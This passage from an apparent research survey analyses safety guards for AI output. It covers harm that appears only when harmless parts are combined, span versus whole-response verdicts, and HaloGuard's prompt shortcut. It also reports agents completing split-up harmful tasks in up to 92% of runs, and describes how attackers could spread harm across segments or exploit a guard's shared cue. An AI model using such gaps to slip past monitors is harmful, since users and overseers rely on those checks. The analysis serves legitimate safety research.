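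Deliberately constructed examples are more conclusive. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 1,434 groups of images that are harmless individually but harmful together. One group suggests a suicide through images of scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. The dataset covers seven kinds of risk, including self-harm, violence and financial crime. For most groups, a language model wrote a harmful scene and divided its visual clues among several images, which image generators then produced. Three language models checked the results, and two people reviewed each group, first looking at every image separately and then judging the sequence.

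Lv and colleagues added an equal number of safe sets as controls. Without these, a guard could score perfectly by treating every group of images as sinister. They set aside 287 sets of each kind for testing:

| System | Unsafe sets flagged | Safe sets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 16.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1% | 18.8% |
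| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 32.8% |
| MiShield | 92.0% | 9.8% |

Lv and colleagues trained a guard, MiShield, on the rest of the data. It names the relevant objects, then describes how they are connected across the images before giving a verdict. Applying the maximum rule to perfect judgments of single images would flag none of the unsafe sets. Commercial moderation services accept one image at a time, so the researchers joined each set into a single picture, and the four services caught between 10% and 30%. Joining the images also lowered GPT-5.4's detection rate from 76% to 59%, so a guard that receives all the parts together can still miss unsafe sets if it processes the images poorly.

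It is hard to catch unsafe sets without also flagging safe ones. Claude Opus 4.6 found almost all the unsafe sets but also flagged a third of the safe controls. GPT-5.4 mistook tickets, cash and handwritten records for evidence of an illegal deal, when the correct reading was collectors trading with each other. Lv and colleagues call this mistake "over-composition", and MiShield makes it too. If one set in 1,000 were unsafe, MiShield's error rates would produce about 100 false alarms for every real case.

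GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude all helped to label the data, which may have improved their scores. Because the researchers started most unsafe sets from a harmful scene, the dataset shows that such combinations exist but not how common they are.

A cleverer aggregation rule can't solve the problem if its only input is the verdicts on the parts. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), which deals with requests to models that generate video with sound, points out that a harmful combination and a harmless one can have the same "benign" label on every part. The maximum, the mean or any other rule would then receive the same input in both cases and return the same answer.

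*Multi2AV-Safety* instead trains a joint score. The loss pushes this score above the highest part score by a set margin when the combination is harmful, and keeps the two scores close when it is harmless. This is almost the reverse of the logic term in SCM, which penalizes a high score for the whole when no part scores high. The paper also shows that a guard can have zero loss under the *Multi2AV-Safety* method and still miss a harmful combination. This happens, for example, if the highest part score is 0.02 in both cases and the joint scores are 0.22 for the harmful combination and 0.04 for the harmless one. The order is right, but 0.22 is below a guard threshold of 0.5.

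Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) offer the closest counterpart in text in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They had a language model split summaries of books and television episodes into events, then retell them in a different order. In their example, a man's violence is followed by a breakup and the woman's outing with someone else. The reordered version is misleading because the outing seems to provoke the violence, even though every event is true.

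FactScore, which used GPT-4o-mini to check facts one at a time, had an AUC of 50.5% on this test, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o-mini reached 64.2% when it read the whole text, the best result among existing methods but still poor. Its score fell to 58.6% when the reordering was slight.

The test concerns truth, so it applies most directly to policies against misinformation or defamation. It also doesn't fully refute the rule, because the retelling does contain a falsehood, the order of events, and a checker could treat that order as a part to verify. Zheng and colleagues built a checker that does this, and it beat the earlier part-by-part methods by over 8%.

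Whether any single part is unsafe can depend on how large the parts are. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 tasks for agents that operate computers, in which the instruction and every screen are harmless on their own but harmful in combination. General-purpose agents carried out the harm in up to 92% of runs, but declined when the user stated it in one sentence. People can also deliberately spread harm across segments that each look harmless.

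When a guard does flag a harmful combination, it may be reacting to the parts, each of which looks slightly suspicious. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) describes a way to separate the two effects. It takes 167 pairs of an image and a prompt that are harmful only together, and presents each pair in four versions: both original parts, the image with a neutral prompt, the prompt with a neutral image, and two neutral parts. Suppose a guard gives these versions scores of 0.80, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05. The effect of the combination is

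0.80 − 0.30 − 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30.

The harmful pair scores 0.75 above the neutral one, so the combination accounts for less than half of the rise. The paper applies this calculation to the internal representations of models that read images and text, but it would work equally well for two sentences in a response.

### The price of judging parts in context

A defender of the rule can reply that all these counterexamples depend on judging the parts in isolation. Judged in context, the sentence about when flats tend to be empty is unsafe because it appears in an answer about a neighbour's flat, and the quoted slogan is safe because it appears in a critical essay. Both kinds of counterexample then seem to disappear.

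The strength of this reply depends on what "in context" means. Suppose it means that a token is unsafe whenever the response up to and including that token is unsafe. Then the last token of an unsafe response is always unsafe, because its context is the entire response, so every unsafe response has an unsafe part. This holds for any response and any policy, so it gives no information about either. The other half of the rule, that a response with an unsafe part is unsafe, follows if we also assume that adding tokens can't make an unsafe response safe.

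The onset labels that Lenin and colleagues use have both properties, so the span-level and whole-response labels agree by construction on every training example. If a guard trained on these labels gives matching verdicts at both levels, it has learned the labelling scheme, but the match is not evidence about which words are harmful.

For example, if an answer becomes unsafe only when all three bland sentences about locks, locksmiths' tools and empty flats are present, the onset falls in whichever sentence comes last. Each sentence is therefore labelled unsafe in two of the six possible orders, although the answer gives the reader the same help in all six. Such a label is useful for deciding when to stop the response, but it is a bad guide for a reviewer who wants to know what made the response unsafe.

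A more substantive definition would call a part unsafe if the response would be safe without it. This treats the three sentences alike, whatever their order, because removing any of them makes the answer safe. But if a response gives the same instructions twice, removing either copy leaves it unsafe, so neither copy counts as unsafe and the rule fails again. Applying the definition also takes a lot of computation, because the whole-response guard has to judge twenty shortened versions of a twenty-sentence response. Any mistakes the guard makes carry over to the verdicts on the parts.

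Using larger parts also helps, with a similar drawback. A paragraph includes the "never" in a warning and often the refutation after a quotation, so the rule fails less often. But larger parts locate the harm less precisely, and when the only part is the whole response, the rule is trivially true. The same problem exists for conversations, since responses that are harmless individually can be harmful together. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that version 1.1 of this safety test covers only single turns and excludes hazards that need a longer context, so it would not cover such cases.

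Whether each half of the rule holds therefore depends on the policy, the size of the parts and the context available to the judge:

| Condition | Does an unsafe part make the response unsafe? | Does an unsafe response have an unsafe part? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy against dangerous instructions | Usually, apart from warnings and some text the user supplied | Yes if one passage is enough to cause harm, no if the help is spread out |
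| Policy against hate, propaganda or false claims | Not when the response quotes in order to criticize or refute | Not when the harm lies in insinuation or a misleading order |
| Parts of a word or phrase, judged alone | Often not, because "never" or a quotation mark may lie outside the part | Often not |
| Parts of a paragraph or more | More often | More often, but with less information about where the harm is |
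| Parts judged with the prompt and the text so far | Only if later text can't redeem earlier text | Always, if "unsafe" means "unsafe so far" |
| Parts judged with the whole response | Always, if an unsafe part means text that makes the response unsafe | Not always, for example when removal is the test and the harm appears twice |

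## Does enforced agreement remove errors or hide them?

If a response were unsafe exactly when at least one of its parts was, every contradiction between the span-level and whole-response verdicts would involve a mistake. Training can remove the contradiction by correcting that mistake or by making the other verdict wrong too, and the verdicts match either way.

There are good reasons to expect enforced agreement to remove errors. The span scores and the whole-response score are trained on different signals, so each can supply information the other lacks. A false flag on one word of a harmless answer should weaken once the guard also has to account for the whole answer. Most guards also act with no human watching, so the provider has to either stop the response or let it run. Contradictory scores don't help it choose, so even a small gain in accuracy leaves users better off.

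Enforcing agreement could hide errors, because a contradiction between the two verdicts is one of the few signs of error that a provider can see without labels. Coupling the verdicts removes that sign everywhere, including from responses on which both verdicts are now wrong. A guard can also reach agreement without judging any better, by basing both verdicts on something that stays the same throughout the response, such as the user's prompt.

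### A case of 1,000 responses

In a made-up example, a provider runs a span-level guard and a whole-response guard on 1,000 responses. Each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, so both are wrong on 10 responses and exactly one is wrong on 180. The whole-response guard is wrong on 90 of those 180.

Now suppose the provider enforces agreement between the two verdicts during training. Each verdict is then wrong on only 8% of responses, but both are wrong on the same ones.

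| | Independent pair | Coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the whole-response verdict | 100 | 80 |
| Disagreements | 180 | 0 |
| Whole-response errors that a disagreement exposes | 90 | 0 |
| Errors left after reviewers check every disagreement | 10 | 80 |

Without reviewers, the coupled pair makes 20 fewer errors than the independent pair. Reviewers who make no mistakes can close that gap by checking about 40 of the independent pair's disagreements, because the whole-response verdict is wrong in half of them. Further reviews put the independent pair ahead. Reviewers could also check the coupled pair's responses at random, but only 8% of those checks would find an error, so finding 20 errors would take about 250 checks.

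Real guards share some of their errors, which shrinks this advantage. If they shared 50 errors instead of 10, checking every disagreement would leave 50, still fewer than the 80 left by coupling. Coupling does better than checking every disagreement only if the separate guards share more than 80 of their 100 errors.

To replace the invented numbers, researchers would need to collect both verdicts on the same labelled responses, before and after coupling. They would count how often each verdict is wrong and how often both are wrong on the same response, then calculate the number of disagreements from them. No published study of safety guards seems to report all of these counts.

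### What one F1 score leaves out

Coupling took the whole-response verdict in this example from 100 errors to 80. Very different changes could produce that result:

| What coupling did | Wrong verdicts put right | Right verdicts made wrong | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected some mistakes | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Corrected many and corrupted almost as many | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Moved both verdicts to a new cue that is right 92% of the time | 92 | 72 | 80 |

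The last row assumes that the cue's errors are independent of the old ones. If the 80 errors split into misses and false alarms the same way in each row, F1 is identical in all three. The shared cue is the most worrying case because its errors occur wherever the cue misleads, so an attacker who identifies the cue can cause them at will.

Published results don't show whether enforced agreement removes errors or hides them, but they set minimums for how many verdicts changed. Li and colleagues added their logic term to SCM. In the smallest version, the resulting changes in misses and false alarms imply that at least 68 wrong verdicts became right and at least 45 right ones became wrong. For the largest version, the minimums are 62 and 25. These counts can't be seen from macro F1, which rose by about one point in both cases. Some of the changes probably didn't come from the logic term, since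 any two training runs will differ on some responses.

Kelp is better evidence for coupling, which mostly removed errors there. On WildGuard prompts, the consistency loss that Li, Wu and colleagues designed removed well over a hundred contradictions and left the last-token F1 almost unchanged. Without the loss, their new head had flagged a token but passed the whole response at least 320 times. The test had 284 unsafe responses, and with an F1 of 0.843, the final verdict missed at most 77 of them. So at least three quarters of the contradictions were false alarms by the token scores, and a reviewer checking them would mostly have confirmed the final verdict.

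Enforcing agreement may also have hidden some errors. Up to 77 missed responses might have had a flagged token that revealed the miss, and the published scores don't show how many of the coupled guard's misses still have one.

### The prompt shortcut in HaloGuard 2.0

The best-documented case of a shared cue comes from HaloGuard 2.0, a streaming guard built by Lenin and colleagues. The agreement between its verdicts came from the data, not from a penalty on contradictions.

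In their first training corpus, 97.8% of the unsafe responses were unsafe from the first token, so the token labels repeated the whole-response label in all but 3,122 of the 478,532 responses. A guard could fit nearly all of this data by scoring each response at the first token, when it had processed almost nothing except the prompt, and keeping that score throughout.

Kelp's penalties for changing scores would not have prevented this, because a constant score never jumps or falls. Kelp does train the scores for the first ten tokens towards "safe", but a guard could score those tokens as safe and then output a verdict based only on the prompt.

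To find out whether their guard was reading the responses, Lenin and colleagues built 332 matched pairs. Each pair has one prompt with two responses, an unsafe one that turns harmful partway through and a safe one that never does. None of the prompts appeared in training. A guard that judges only the prompt has to give both responses the same verdict. The guard trained on the first corpus did so in 86% of pairs (the counts here come from the published percentages):

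| Responses flagged | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the unsafe one (correct) | 46 | 13.9% |
| Both | 152 | 45.8% |
| Neither | 134 | 40.4% |
| Only the safe one | 0 | 0% |

On the unsafe responses, the median first flag came 40 tokens before the harm began.

The guard got 46 pairs right and none backwards, which suggests that the response had some influence in the right direction, but that the prompt usually put both responses on the same side of the threshold. Lenin and colleagues take the zero in the last row as proof that the guard was judging the prompt, since a guard that read the responses would sometimes get a pair backwards. That argument is weak because a perfect guard would never get a pair backwards either, and a guard that used only the prompt would never get one right. Comparing the two responses' highest scores, instead of just their verdicts, would show how much influence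 the response had.

Their other evidence is harder to dismiss. An intermediate version scored the first token of a response at 0.59 when the guard went on to flag the response wrongly and 0.24 when it didn't. One token can hardly account for that gap, so most of it must come from the prompt.

Even in training, the prompt was an imperfect guide to whether the response was safe. At most 55% of the responses to harmful prompts in the first corpus were unsafe. The prompt is a much worse guide in ordinary use. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) describes 41,944 prompt-response pairs from seven models, in which at least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe. Only 8.5% of the prompts got a harmful response from any of the models. A guard that judged the prompt instead of the response would mostly block safe answers, even though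 its token scores would always agree with its final verdict.

### What the correction fixed

Lenin and colleagues collected the guard's errors on their own development data and their six test benchmarks. They threw out the cases where they thought the benchmark was wrong or followed a different policy, and sorted the rest by type. Besides flags that came from the prompt, the guard had trouble with innocent uses of alarming words (such as "coke" for the drink), refusals that turn into compliance, and very short harmful answers. They used the errors of each type as seeds for a language model to write new examples.

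The resulting second corpus contains 106,043 responses. It pairs safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt, so neither the prompt nor the topic reveals the label. About half of the unsafe responses begin with safe text. Lenin and colleagues trained a copy of the guard on this corpus alone, then averaged its weights with the original's and released the resulting model.

Average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell from 1,465 to 912. The largest F1 gains were 17.4 points on XSTest and 13.0 on WildGuard's test set. Both consist mainly of safe responses to prompts that sound harmful, where judging the prompt causes the most errors. But the miss rate on WildGuard's test set rose slightly, from 28.7% to 30.1%, so the new guard missed at least three or four unsafe responses that the old one had caught.

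It is unclear whether F1 rose because the guard now reads the responses. Lenin and colleagues give no matched-pair score for the released model, and two of their earlier experiments suggest that F1 does not predict that score well.

The first is the attempt in which different models wrote the safe and unsafe twins. Matched-pair accuracy rose from 13.9% to 88%, but average F1 rose by only 0.16 points, perhaps because the guard had partly learned to distinguish the models' writing styles. The test pairs came from the same pipeline as the training pairs, so this shortcut could also have raised accuracy there, in which case the guard had replaced one shortcut with another. Benchmark F1 revealed the problem because the benchmark responses didn't share the difference in style.

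The other experiment suggests the opposite. Lenin and colleagues compared the averaged model with the corrective model on its own. For harm that starts partway through a response, the corrective model had a recall of 72.6%, against 47.6% for the averaged model, but its average F1 was lower, at 76.3 against 81.0. They attribute the lower F1 partly to the corrective model's compressed scores, which no single threshold separates well. Selecting by F1 would still have favored the averaged model, even though it was worse at finding where a response turns harmful.

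All of this evidence comes from the product's developer. Lenin and two co-authors work for Astroware AI, which makes HaloGuard, and they wrote the policy, the test pairs and the corrective data. They kept benchmark responses and near-copies out of training, but a guard trained on examples modelled on its benchmark failures should still improve on those benchmarks, and that part of the gain may not carry over to other text. The 13.9% figure is more believable because it is unflattering, although a bad starting point also makes the repair look better.

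### Early flags as foresight

HaloGuard's early flags look like a fault, but it is less clear whether other guards' early flags are. In *NExT-Guard*'s timing test on 300 unsafe responses, Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter streaming model and SCM-7B, both trained on token labels, tended to raise their first flags before the onsets that human annotators had marked.

*NExT-Guard* attributes this to overfitting on keywords. In some of its examples, Qwen3Guard flags the response too early even without a prompt, so a prompt shortcut can't be the whole explanation. The paper's method closely matched the human marks, but the researchers had picked responses in which the harm was easy to locate, which probably suits a method that looks for explicit signals.

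An early flag might also be a correct prediction. Li and colleagues trained SCM on whole-response labels so that it would anticipate harm, and Kavumba and colleagues train their guard to give a high score before anything harmful appears. Every response in the timing test contained harm, so each early stop was a correct prediction and spared the user the harmful part.

The opening of a response carries a lot of information. The study of seven models measured guards by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance over all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect guard. Guards trained only on complete responses reached about 85–95% of their full-response score after reading a third of the text. With the prompt alone, guards scored between 0.05 and 0.51, compared with up to 0.885 when they could read the response. A flag a third of the way through could therefore easily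 be a good prediction, but a flag on the first few words is based on little besides the prompt.

If a timing test contains only unsafe responses, a guard can score well by using a shortcut instead of foreseeing unsafe content. Kavumba and colleagues count a flag as on time if it comes before the end of the first unsafe sentence, so a guard that flagged every response at its first token would get a perfect score. For this kind of reason, they report false alarms on XSTest alongside the timing results.

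Sampling continuations from the point of the flag would be a better test. If a guard flags the lock answer at "That said" and 13 of 16 sampled continuations are harmful, the flag was a reasonable prediction. If the guard flags "I can't help you" and only 2 of 16 continuations are harmful, the flag was a bad prediction, even if the original response went on to explain how to open the lock. The continuations have to come from the model that the guard protects. A model without safety training would comply with almost any harmful request, so a guard that judged only the prompt would seem to be predicting the response.

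Matched pairs are an easier check. HaloGuard's first version flagged the unsafe response in 198 of the 332 pairs, and in 152 of those (77%) it flagged the safe one too. Most of its flags therefore can't have depended on what would happen later in the response. Nobody seems to have published either test for the two guards in *NExT-Guard*'s comparison.

### Counting contradictions and errors together

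The closest thing to a before-and-after study comes from forecasting. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 estimate the probabilities of related events separately, which often produced impossible combinations. In their example, a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second event can't be more likely than the first.

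The smallest change that removes the contradiction is to set both estimates to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both estimates improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first estimate was exactly right and the change makes it wrong. The total squared error falls in both cases, from 0.020 to 0.005 and from 0.040 to 0.025. In general, moving to the nearest consistent pair can't increase the total squared error as long as the true values are consistent, but it can still make the one estimate that matters to the user less accurate.

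Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller language model to revise each group of forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them. One part of its loss rewards accuracy, another penalizes contradictions, and a third keeps the new forecasts close to the old ones. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened (1 or 0). Lower is better for everything in this table, which gives changes from the original forecasts:

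| Method | Brier score | Probabilities that should add up to 1 | Probabilities in an impossible order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained without the penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained without the forecaster's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

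The first two rows are the most relevant to the dispute. Adding the penalty made the remaining contradictions much smaller, but accuracy changed no more than it would by chance. The forecasts were about as wrong as before, and less of the error was visible. Most of the accuracy gain came from the reasoning, since without it the model removed nearly as much contradiction but gained less than a third as much accuracy. GPT-5.1 removed every contradiction but made the forecasts worse.

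The penalty can still be useful. Someone who has to act on several forecasts at once needs them to be consistent with each other, and the penalty achieved that without measurably reducing accuracy. A provider that has to explain its decisions to users might value consistent verdicts for the same reason.

Forecasting is also an easier case for enforced agreement because the laws of probability have no exceptions, whereas the rule linking a response to its parts does. For example, the three bland sentences about locks and empty flats have a whole-response score of 0.90 and a highest sentence score of 0.35. If the correct values are 1 for the response and 0 for every sentence judged alone, the smallest change that satisfies the rule sets both scores to 0.625 and raises the total squared error from 0.13 to 0.53.
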